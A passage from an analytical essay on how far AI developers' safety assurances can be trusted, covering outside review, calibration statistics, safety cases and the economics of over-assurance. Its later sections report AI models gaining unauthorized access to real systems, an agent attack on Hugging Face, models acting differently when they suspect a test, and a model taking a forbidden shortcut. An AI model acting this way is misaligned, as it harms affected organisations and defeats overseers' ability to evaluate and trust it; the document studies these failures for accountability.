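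On 5 November, METR published two documents based on the fuller access, about whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Under these terms, METR was able to publish that finding even though Anthropic probably didn't welcome it.

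The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the limits of the arrangement. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. That reason is believable, and keeping such information from competitors may itself be good for safety. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But it said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outside expert who could see it might have interpreted it differently.

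Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR, and that the two organizations are too close. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw.

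Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority. A bank can't ask its supervisor to leave, whereas METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. A developer also decides which evaluators to invite. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing. But "No" is too strong an answer to whether METR is a meaningful check, because a reviewer without power over a company can still embarrass it or make it correct its argument. METR thought an earlier risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and in May it published its original review together with an updated one that anticipated changes to the report (METR, 2026).

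### Why a review is not a guarantee

A reviewer gives an opinion about the developer's evidence but doesn't promise to answer for the result, as a guarantor would. If a catastrophe followed, METR's "best guess" could have been reasonable and still wrong. METR hasn't promised to compensate anyone, and it can't repair Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic decides what to build and release, so it can't pass its responsibility to METR.

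A favorable review may also be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer's models are dangerous, and the developer's tests clear 95% of safe models but also half of dangerous ones. After the tests come back clean, the chance of danger is still about 5.5% (0.05 ÷ 0.905). If an outside reviewer then confirms that the developer ran the tests correctly and reported them honestly, the reader can rule out some kinds of cheating, but the tests are still just as likely to miss a dangerous model. To bring the figure down much further, the reviewer would need better tests.

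Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that good tests for this kind of risk don't exist yet. An accountant can compare a company's books with its bank statements, but AI companies don't make standardized safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and it is hard to tell whether a model that does well on alignment tests is well behaved or has just learned to pass them. Cotra values outside evaluation but thinks it is premature to call it "auditing" or "verifying", and that the evidence needs to be public so that researchers can develop standards. Anthropic's redactions make that harder, even when METR's judgment is good.

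For a hospital, the most useful outside review would be a narrower one, in which a tester tries to make the billing agent open patient records, using the hospital's own setup, and reports exactly what happened. The tester could promise to spend four weeks trying and to report every successful attempt, but shouldn't promise that the agent will never open patient records, because the tester has no control over the company's next update.

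### Whether a named person should sign

After the Nimrod Review, the British armed forces gave named senior officers, called duty holders, personal responsibility for the safety of the aircraft under their command. The main argument for a similar system at AI companies is that people read more carefully when they have to sign. A chief executive who must certify that outside testers had four weeks with a model will probably ask whether they did. Naming someone also makes it harder for a company to excuse an incident by saying that a committee had reviewed the matter and everyone had relied on everyone else.

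A company can also use the named person as a scapegoat. In 2023, the SEC sued the software company SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, after Russian hackers had used the company's software to break into customers' networks. Among other things, the SEC accused them of overstating the company's security practices in a statement on its website. The SEC did not sue the chief executive, and Brown had warned colleagues about security weaknesses. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 but let the claim about the website go forward. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, after Brown had spent two years defending himself.

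Blaming individuals can also distract from what made their mistakes likely. Haddon-Cave criticized ten people by name, but he also blamed years of budget cuts and reorganizations that had drawn the Ministry of Defence's attention away from safety. Other people working under the same pressures might have produced much the same safety case.

Signers also learn to protect themselves. Many chief executives have responded to Sarbanes-Oxley by having the managers below them sign similar certificates. This can bring bad news to the top, but it also gives the executives more people to blame. An AI company's safety lead who faced prison over a bad release might ask for another month of testing, which could be what the public would want. Or they might ask a lawyer for a statement too narrow to be false, or avoid asking engineers questions whose answers would make it impossible to sign.

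These are good reasons to be careful about who signs and what they sign for, but a signature is still worth having. The signer should be the chief executive or someone else who can stop the release. A safety lead who can only advise against it shouldn't answer for the decision, though the company should record any objection and show it to outside reviewers. Penalties should apply to false or reckless statements about what the company did and knew. If an executive could go to prison because an honest estimate turned out to be wrong, few sensible people would take the job, and those who did would have good reason to say as little as possible.

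The chief executive of the company supplying the hospital's agent could reasonably sign this: "We tested this version of the agent for four weeks on a copy of a hospital network. It left the billing system twice. We fixed both causes and repeated the tests, and I know of no other incident." The executive can check these facts before signing, and a court can check them afterwards, except for the last clause, which concerns the executive's own knowledge. The company should still promise the hospital that the agent will stay in the billing system and that the company will pay if it doesn't, because the executive's personal assets won't cover a $2 million loss.

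## Whether public safety claims can be calibrated

Before signing a safety assurance, a chief executive can check whether testers spent four weeks on an agent. It is much harder to check the engineers' estimate that the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of leaving the billing system at a particular hospital. People usually check forecasters by comparing many of their forecasts with what happened. That works well for rain, but the most important AI safety claims concern events that are rare or have never happened, and the systems change every few months.

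### Scoring a forecaster

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain, on about 80% of the days when she says 80%, and so on. The weather on a single day is almost no evidence of whether she is well calibrated.

In 1950 Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed a score that forecasters still use. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and a lower score is better.

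Suppose the hospital company's engineers forecast each evening whether the agent will fail to finish the day's bills. They give a 20% chance of failure on each of ten evenings, and it fails on two. Their Brier score, where lower is better, is (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) ÷ 10 = 0.16. A colleague who said 50% every time would score 0.25, and one who said 0% every time would score 0.2. The engineers are perfectly calibrated, but someone who could pick out the two failures in advance would score better, because the Brier score also rewards telling the cases apart.

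The score is much less useful for rare events. Suppose that in one year the agent strays at one of the company's 1,000 hospitals, costing that hospital $2 million. The engineers, who gave each hospital a 1 in 1,000 chance of this, score 0.000999. A salesperson who said it would never happen anywhere scores 0.001. The two scores differ by about a tenth of a percent, even though the salesperson was certain and wrong.

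Other scoring rules penalize this kind of mistake more. The logarithmic score, for example, gives an infinite penalty for calling an event impossible if it then happens. But no rule can show much about the accuracy of forecasts from events that haven't occurred. If one developer puts the annual chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10,000, ten years without a catastrophe would be about 99% likely on the first estimate and 99.9% likely on the second.

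### How much failure-free use a number needs

A statistician can ask how long a record without incidents has to be before it supports a particular estimate of risk. If the annual chance of an incident at one hospital is *p*, and incidents are independent, the chance that a company sees none in *n* hospital-years is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The company wants to claim that *p* is below 1 in 1,000. If *p* were exactly 1 in 1,000, the probability of a clean record over *n* hospital-years would be 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>. To make the claim with 95% confidence, the company needs this probability to be at most 5%, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999, or about 3,000 hospital-years. With 1,000 customers, that takes three years. By a shortcut called the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

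If one incident occurs, the company has to count the chance of seeing either none or one:

0.999<sup>*n*</sup> + *n* × 0.001 × 0.999<sup>*n*−1</sup> = 0.05

This gives about 4,700 hospital-years, so the company now has to wait nearly five years. It can't fix the cause and keep its old clean record, because if it treats the repaired agent as a new system, it has to start counting from zero.

By the same calculation, a year's trial at 50 hospitals without an incident supports only a claim that the rate is below about 1 in 17. For a claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, "95% confidence" means that if the rate were actually 1 in 1,000 or higher, a record as clean as the one observed would occur at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean the claim has a 95% chance of being true, because that chance also depends on what else people know about the agent.

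### Why the calculation is optimistic for AI

The calculation treats each hospital-year as an independent trial. But 1,000 hospitals running the same version of an agent share its flaws, so in some respects the company has run only one trial.

The rate also has to stay the same. If the company moves to a new model every two months, 1,000 hospitals provide only about 167 hospital-years of evidence on each version, enough to support a claim of roughly 1 in 56. The earlier versions' records are still relevant if the new one is similar, but nobody has a good way to determine how relevant they are. Lee and colleagues propose connecting safety claims to live measurements, so that the argument changes when the system does. In health care, *Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) similarly argues that evidence from a single point in time is not enough for systems whose output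 varies, and calls for developers to keep monitoring for slow drift after release. Both proposals would make a claim more current, but neither would provide 3,000 hospital-years of evidence on a model that is replaced after two months.

Attackers cause a different problem, because they don't choose inputs at random. An agent could handle three years of ordinary billing without an incident, and that record would accurately measure how it performs when nobody is attacking it. The agent could still fail at every hospital within a week once somebody discovers which sentence to hide in an invoice.

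Finally, the company has to notice its failures. If it detects only half of them, it needs about 6,000 hospital-years with no recorded incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates how hard detection can be even for a developer that is looking. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. The search had missed some transcripts of tests with internet access, and these contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no others as serious. The later search provides much better evidence than the first, but readers of the first announcement could not have known that a case was missing.

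### Aircraft software and the Space Shuttle

Engineers met this difficulty long before AI agents. Regulators expect the most critical systems on an airliner to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years. In a 1993 paper, the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed why testing can't establish such a figure for software. They also showed that if all you know about a program is that it has run for some time without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Good design practices and a record of success with similar programs help, but Littlewood and Strigini thought they provided far too little evidence to establish such a low failure rate. They advised against designing systems that need software to be that reliable.

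A claim of 1 in 1,000 per hospital per year is modest by comparison, and a company with a stable product could eventually support it. A claim that a model has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe is closer to the aircraft problem, because there is only one world to observe.

When people have no record on which to base an estimate, the estimate may reflect what they would like to be true. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, wrote an appendix to its report comparing estimates of the chance that a flight would end in the loss of the shuttle and its crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

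NASA had flown 24 missions without losing a shuttle before *Challenger*'s last flight. That record had about a 79% chance of occurring at the engineers' estimated loss rate of 1 in 100 and was almost certain at the managers' rate of 1 in 100,000, so it gave little reason to prefer either figure. The program eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles. The chance of at least two losses in that many missions is about 39% at the engineers' rate and less than one in a million at the managers' rate.

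NASA officials told Feynman that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0." He wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials had confused the two, like someone who reads the shopper's list in Anscombe's supermarket example as the detective's record of what the shopper bought. An AI developer can make the same mistake if its staff report that risk is low because the company has committed to keeping it low.

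### What readers hear in "unlikely"

Most AI developers don't give figures that anyone could compare with a record of outcomes. They use words, which readers interpret differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts described an attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility." Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, meant odds of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

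Readers often misjudge what probability words are meant to convey, even when they can see the definitions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes a scale on which "unlikely" means a probability below 33% and "very unlikely" means below 10%. In a 2009 experiment, the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues showed just over 200 volunteers sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probabilities the panel meant. Even volunteers who could look at the scale tended to give answers closer to 50% than the panel intended, and their answers varied widely. Answers improved when the sentences gave the numerical range next to the word. Budescu and others later found much the same in 24 countries.

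Verbal probabilities become more ambiguous when an argument combines several of them. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behavior generally was "very unlikely," and that catastrophic harm from it was "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. A reader going only by the words might take these to mean 1% and 80%, which leaves a 0.2% chance of unmitigated harm by this route (0.01 × 0.2). Another might take them to mean 10% and 55%, which leaves 4.5% (0.1 × 0.45), more than 20 times as much. Both readings are reasonable.

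In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low." The company said it had become less certain after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The change is informative, and Anthropic did what an honest forecaster should by announcing it. But a customer can't tell whether the company thought the risk had doubled or increased tenfold. Both ratings will look right if no catastrophe follows, and Anthropic could defend either one if a catastrophe does occur, since low-probability events sometimes happen.

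### Putting numbers on a safety case

A safety case can draw on design, monitoring and emergency plans as well as on a count of failures. A developer could then state how confident it is in the whole argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) attempts this with Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. The method breaks the main claim into smaller ones until each rests directly on evidence. Reviewers check the logic and look for "defeaters" (reasons to doubt a step) before assigning probabilities to the smallest claims and combining them.

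Barrett and colleagues used part of an existing template for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. In this part, the developer claims that if a new type of AI-enabled attack appears, it will detect the attack and take the model offline within seven days. For that to be true, monitoring has to detect the attack within one day, staff have to revise the safety case within another five, and the developer has to switch the model off within one more. Barrett and colleagues gave these three steps probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, respectively.

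Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.43. The argument also contains four linking assumptions, including that these three steps are enough, and doubts about those assumptions lower the result to about 0.2. A more cautious method adds up the doubts instead, where the doubt about a claim is 1 minus its probability. The chance that at least one claim is false can't be greater than this sum, even if the claims depend on each other. Here the sum is more than 1, so the method guarantees no confidence.

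To be 95% confident in this part of the argument, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components, because 0.993<sup>7</sup> is about 0.95. A complete safety case has many more components. This one includes the claim that executives will switch off a profitable model within a day, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would make anyone 99.3% sure of that.

Barrett and colleagues assumed the values 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for illustration. They also tried producing such numbers by asking 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to act as a panel of experts, with roles such as economist and futurist, and to revise their estimates over up to five rounds. The panel gave a 67% probability to the concern that developers have incentives not to shut a model down, and 19% to the concern that models scheme to get around fine-tuning. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus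 whose answers were already known, the panel was better calibrated than the site's users.

That test is a sensible start, but its questions were about public events whose outcomes could be checked later. No one has a comparable set of hundreds of questions with known answers about whether AI models scheme. The panel's estimates also varied little when the researchers repeated the exercise, which they count in its favor, but copies of one model can easily make the same mistake.

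The researchers found it hard to justify numbers and saw more value in the discipline of looking for doubts. They pointed out that under both methods, every extra claim lowers the total confidence, so a thorough safety case can look worse than a careless one. Independent lines of evidence for the same claim can raise confidence, but their calculation didn't include any.

A weather forecaster's track record shows how much confidence her forecasts deserve. If she has been right 19 times out of 20 when forecasting sun, you can be 95% confident the next time she forecasts it. Frontier AI developers have no such record for their safety cases. Few have published complete ones, and none has a long series of cases that later events proved right or wrong.

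### Whether developers will make high-assurance cases

Some AI safety researchers doubt that developers will produce convincing safety cases for the systems that most need them, those that outperform top human experts at almost all intellectual work. In one version of this argument, the target is less than a 0.25% chance that a company causes an existential catastrophe over its lifetime, and the estimated chance that companies will make such a case is less than 20% if they build these systems within four years.

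One difficulty is security, because the case would have to show that even the best state hackers couldn't steal the model. Another is scheming, in which a model behaves well to gain an opportunity to pursue other goals. Even if all the evidence from tests and research were favorable and lowered the probability of scheming to 3%, the developer would still need another argument to cut the risk about twelvefold. Controls on what the model can do might not achieve that.

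The same argument implies that companies wouldn't wait until they had a good enough case, since waiting could take years and competitors would overtake them. It also implies that even a relatively careful company probably shouldn't wait if it could use its models to reduce the danger from less careful companies. On this view, researchers should spend less time on tests that could only reassure people and more on tests that could produce clear evidence of danger.

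These percentages are one person's judgments, and nobody can check their calibration either. The 0.25% target is also very demanding, and a case for 5% would be easier to make. But the argument about evidence doesn't depend much on the exact figures. If experts start with substantially different views about scheming and the available tests shift those views only a little, they will still disagree. A company could then be right that its model is safe without being able to show it.

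### Containment claims and the July 2026 incidents

Claims about containment are easier to compare with events. California alleges that OpenAI had assured the public of constant oversight and strong sandboxes before its agents attacked Hugging Face. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an unusually automated cyberattack. It reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that the models were its own.

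The attack counts against any such assurance, but nobody can say how badly calibrated OpenAI was, because it hadn't published an estimate of how often a sandbox would fail. It could have published one, since the 80 or more losses of control that California cites are enough to base a forecast on. OpenAI's August account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), discusses how far the company's safeguards covered internal evaluations, which outsiders might usefully have asked about beforehand.

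Like OpenAI, Anthropic had a problem, and it disclosed its first three cases on 30 July. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported on its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic uses on its generally available models were off.

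Nine of the 43 runs, or 21%, went out of bounds, which suggests an underlying rate between about 10% and 35%. This small sample gives a useful estimate because the behavior was common. The estimate applies only to that challenge under those conditions, so the hospital couldn't use it to predict what an agent with working safeguards would do in a billing system. But if Anthropic had forecast that fewer than 1% of such runs would go out of bounds, the test would have refuted the forecast within days.

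Outsiders also need someone to record the incidents. Pho reported that the attack on Hugging Face fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, so a researcher who scored developers using only California's mandatory reports would have missed the best-known failure of the year.

### When a model suspects a test

In November 2026, Help Net Security reported that Anthropic had rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low. A few weeks later, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) described tests of a pre-release version. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

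The two findings don't contradict each other. A model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would, as Anthropic asks Claude to do. But good behavior in a test is weaker evidence if the model may have behaved well because it was a test. Suppose evaluators run 1,000 tests and see no serious misbehavior. By the rule of three, the rate is probably below 0.3%. If they count only the 4% of runs in which the model didn't suspect a test, they have 40 runs, and the rate could be as high as about 7%.

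Discarding the other 960 runs is the most pessimistic way to treat them. To do better, evaluators would need to know how much the model's suspicion changes its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) mainly criticizes the Mythos 5.2 system card for giving almost no estimate of this. Anthropic did examine the model's internal workings during automated audits and found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting that affect a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. But that effect could make the choice better, worse, or different in a way unrelated to safety.

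One small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behavior a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave models a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. Anyone who saw only the 7% would have underestimated the rate without that line by a factor of almost five. With the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). peralice did the work in a couple of days, used one artificial task for this comparison and calls the results very tentative.

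It would help to know how often models suspect a test during ordinary work. If Mythos 5.2 thinks it is probably in a test while it is handling a hospital's bills, its behavior in tests may be a fairly good guide to its behavior in real work. That would be an odd basis for an assurance, and it would stop working as soon as the model learned to tell tests from real work.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI repeated the Mythos 5 incident in simulation. They found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model seems to have believed that nothing was real. A developer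 who takes credit for passes in a set of tests therefore shouldn't dismiss failures in the same tests by saying that the model knew it was being tested.

Anthropic bases its "low" rating on more than good behavior. METR, for example, accepted a similar rating for earlier models mainly because they weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But evaluators also measure capability with tests, and a model that recognized a test could hide what it can do.

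### What outsiders can score now

Outsiders can score claims about things that happen often, will happen soon and have a date attached. A developer could publish forecasts such as these when it releases a model:

- In the next three months, our monitors will confirm between 5 and 20 cases of the model using a password that nobody gave it (80%).
- An outside team with four weeks of access will find a way around our safeguards against cyber misuse (60%).
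- We will replace this model in our main product within six months (90%).

None of these concerns a catastrophe, but a developer that is regularly surprised by small failures deserves less trust when it calls a large one very unlikely. A small number of forecasts can also reveal serious overconfidence. If a well-calibrated developer made 20 independent forecasts at 80%, 12 or fewer would come true only about 3% of the time. The developer shouldn't choose all the questions itself, since it could improve its record by forecasting things it already knows.

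Regular reports make calibration easier to check. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes further cases, such as models getting around access restrictions, as part of an effort to report more often than the company does in its risk reports. If each report gave a probability for the same dated event, such as a Claude model gaining unauthorized access to another company's systems before the end of 2027, readers could learn something about Anthropic's calibration before 2028. A good forecaster's upward and downward revisions should roughly balance, after allowing for their size. If the revisions were nearly always upward, readers could conclude that Anthropic's initial estimates were too low.

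A company can sometimes make a rare harm easier to measure by dividing it into parts. Suppose the hospital agent tries to leave the billing system about twice a year at each hospital, and the access controls stop all but 1 in 2,000 attempts. Together these give the engineers' figure of 1 in 1,000 per hospital per year. The company can count the attempts from its logs, because 1,000 hospitals produce about 2,000 of them a year. It can test the controls without the agent, by writing a program that makes 6,000 varied attempts to get through. If none succeeds, the rule of three supports the figure of 1 in 2,000. An attacker, or a cleverer model, may still try something that the program didn't. But access controls are ordinary software, so they work the same way in a test as they do in use.

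## Why developers over-assure and what could change that

Over-assurance means giving an assurance stronger than the speaker's evidence supports. A company can do this even when its own estimate of the risk is honest. Sometimes the company is lying, but in many cases its employees probably have little reason to question a claim that helps sales. Whether over-assurance benefits a company depends on a few quantities that customers, courts and legislators can change.

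### When an assurance pays

A company profits from giving an assurance if

*G* > *p* × *q* × *L*

where *G* is what the company gains by giving it, *p* is the chance of the harm, *q* is the chance that someone holds the company to account if the harm occurs, and *L* is what the company then has to pay.

Suppose two companies sell agents to large hospitals. If an agent opens patient records, it causes a $5 million loss. One company's agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing this each year, and the other's has a 1 in 100 chance. Hospitals can't tell the agents apart, but they will pay an extra $20,000 a year for one with a warranty that covers the whole loss.

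The safer seller expects to pay out $5,000 a year per hospital under such a warranty, so it gains $15,000 by offering one. The riskier seller expects to pay out $50,000, so it would lose $30,000. Because only the safer seller offers the warranty, a hospital can tell which agent is safer without testing either. The price is also fair to the hospital, which can infer that an agent without a warranty comes from the riskier seller and would cost it an average of $50,000 a year in incidents.

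The economist Michael Spence made this kind of reasoning famous in 1973 with a model of education. Employers can infer from a degree that someone is able, even if that person learned nothing useful, as long as less able people find a degree harder to get. Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, studied what buyers can learn from warranties. Like a degree, a warranty is informative because offering one costs a bad seller more than a good seller.

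The warranty stops being informative if the riskier seller can afford to offer it too. The table shows what each seller gains or loses per hospital per year.

| What happens after an incident | Seller with a 1 in 1,000 risk | Seller with a 1 in 100 risk |
|---|---|---|
| The seller always pays the full $5 million. | Gains $15,000 | Loses $30,000 |
| Only one claim in five succeeds. | Gains $19,000 | Gains $10,000 |
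| The contract caps liability at $200,000. | Gains $19,800 | Gains $18,000 |

In this example, the riskier seller stays out only if it expects to pay more than $2 million after an incident, since 1% of $2 million is the $20,000 it gains. Developers' standard terms often cap liability far below $2 million. Claims can also fail because the hospital never notices the incident, can't prove the agent caused it, or decides a lawsuit isn't worth the trouble. *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality* (Golding, 1982), a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, considers the case where some customers don't seek redress.

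A weak warranty also gives the riskier seller little reason to improve. Suppose it could cut its risk to 1 in 1,000 by spending $10,000 a year per hospital on testing. Under a full warranty, the testing would save $45,000 a year in payments. Under the $200,000 cap, it would save only $1,800, so the company wouldn't do it.

### Claims that cost nothing

A developer that writes "will not" on its website but gives no warranty in the contract may risk very little by doing so. Economists call a claim cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can still convey rough information, and that it generally conveys more when the speaker and the listener want similar things.

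Suppose a developer knows how safe its agent is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and wants hospitals to think it is 10 points safer than it is. If developers reported exact scores, one whose agent was at 40 would report 50. Hospitals would learn to subtract 10, so the developer would report 60, and soon hospitals could learn nothing from the scores.

Two broad descriptions can still be informative. If developers below 30 say "fairly safe" and those above 30 say "very safe," hospitals will take the words to mean about 15 and 65, the middle of each range. A developer at 25 wants hospitals to think 35, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it honestly says "fairly safe." If developers wanted to seem 25 points safer than they are, every developer would say "very safe."

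If readers can't check a risk report, "low" or "very low" may therefore be about as precise a rating as they could believe. Asking for a number helps only if someone can later hold the developer to it.

Most false claims carry some penalty, such as a fine or an embarrassing news story. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds such penalties to the model and finds that almost every speaker still exaggerates. Listeners aren't systematically fooled, because they expect exaggeration and discount for it. But they also discount honest claims. If every developer describes its agent as one grade safer than it is, hospitals will take a truthful "moderate risk" to mean "high risk," so an honest developer has to exaggerate to be understood.

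There is also a limit to how strong a claim can be, so many developers end up making the strongest one available, and hospitals can't tell which of them are safest. Harsher consequences for lying reduce the exaggeration, and in Kartik's model it nearly disappears if the consequences are harsh enough.

### Companies that cannot pay

A company can't pay more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm, and who will therefore treat the accident as though it cost $30,000. Shavell argues that such people and companies will take up dangerous activities too readily and may take too little care. They also have less reason to buy insurance. In the example, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses the person would never have had to bear.

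AI companies are especially exposed to this problem because one flaw can affect every customer. Suppose the riskier seller serves 1,000 hospitals, and its 1 in 100 risk is the chance that a faulty update makes the agent open records at all of them in the same year. The average loss is still $50,000 per hospital per year. But if the company has only $100 million in assets, it can't pay the $5 billion it would owe. It expects to pay an average of $1 million a year, or $1,000 per hospital, so it can profitably offer a "full" warranty for $20,000.

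*Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) separates this problem from another that economists had often treated as the same. Some defendants "disappear" because victims can't identify them, can't prove what caused the harm or don't think it worth suing. Others are "judgment proof" because they lose in court but don't pay the full amount. These include rich companies whose liability the law caps. In the formula, disappearing reduces *q* and being judgment proof reduces *L*, so a remedy for one may not fix the other. For example, if a hospital uses two companies' agents and can't prove which agent opened its records, it doesn't help that both companies are insured.

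Shavell thought that negligence rules suffered less from the problem than strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care owes nothing, so even a poor company has a strong reason to take it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan reply that a careless company can escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened anyway, which can remove the advantage of negligence rules. That defense could often succeed for AI agents, whose failures are hard to trace to a particular missed test.

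The model barely applies to catastrophes. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing $10 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $1 billion a year. A developer worth $1 trillion would expect to pay only $100 million a year, even if a court could take everything it had. It would have no financial reason to spend $500 million a year on safeguards that removed the risk, even though they would prevent $1 billion a year in expected damage. Insurance can't close a gap this large, as Anthropic suggested when it warned investors that the whole industry might be unable to cover such harm.

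A sufficiently bad catastrophe might also leave nobody to collect compensation. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes a 1911 dam collapse that killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to pass such a law. AI company leaders would suffer too, which gives them a reason for care that the formula leaves out, but a promise of compensation would still be worthless. For these risks, the useful assurances are about what a developer will do beforehand, and someone has to be able to enforce them before any harm occurs.

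### Competition and overconfidence

Competition increases *G*, because a developer that gives a weaker assurance than its rival may lose the whole sale. Suppose two equally risky sellers compete for 1,000 hospitals and earn $30,000 a year from each. If both admit to a 1 in 100 risk of harm, they split the market and earn $15 million each. If only one says harm "will not" happen, it wins 800 hospitals. With liability capped at $200,000, the false assurance costs it an expected $2,000 per hospital, so it earns $22.4 million and its honest rival earns $6 million. If both say harm "will not" happen, they split the market and earn $14 million each.

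Each seller earns more by over-assuring, whatever its rival does, although both would earn more if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Wildeford describes competition over safety practices the same way, arguing that escaping it may take outside enforcement. In this example, full liability would be enough, because a false assurance would then cost the seller $50,000 per hospital, more than the sale is worth.

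Current penalties for AI developers are far below that level. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher contrasts the $1 million maximum penalty in California's SB 53 with reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, Anthropic would earn $1 million in about half an hour. Gallagher also cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who argued in 2024 that even a company founded to promote safety will face pressure to maximize profit, because it needs investors and computing power to stay at the frontier.

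Gallagher's account of xAI shows that a definite promise may achieve little when the company judges its own compliance. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, saying that the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit.

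The formula assumes that a company knows its own risk, which it may not. If the riskier seller believes its risk is 1 in 1,000, it will offer the full warranty and expect to profit. With 1,000 independent hospitals, it will collect $20 million a year and pay out about $50 million. The hospitals are covered until the money runs out, but they were wrong to take the warranty as a sign of safety, because it showed only that the seller was confident. Overconfident sellers will also tend to offer the most generous terms, so an unusually generous warranty may reflect overconfidence rather than low risk.

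A company that depends on its product being safe is likely to be overconfident that it is. Employees who think a model is too dangerous to release are more likely to leave, and those who remain hear mostly from one another. Higher penalties do little to correct this overconfidence, because someone who is sure there will be no incident doesn't worry about the size of the fine. The company needs someone who can correct its estimate of *p*.

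### Silence, vagueness and too many warnings

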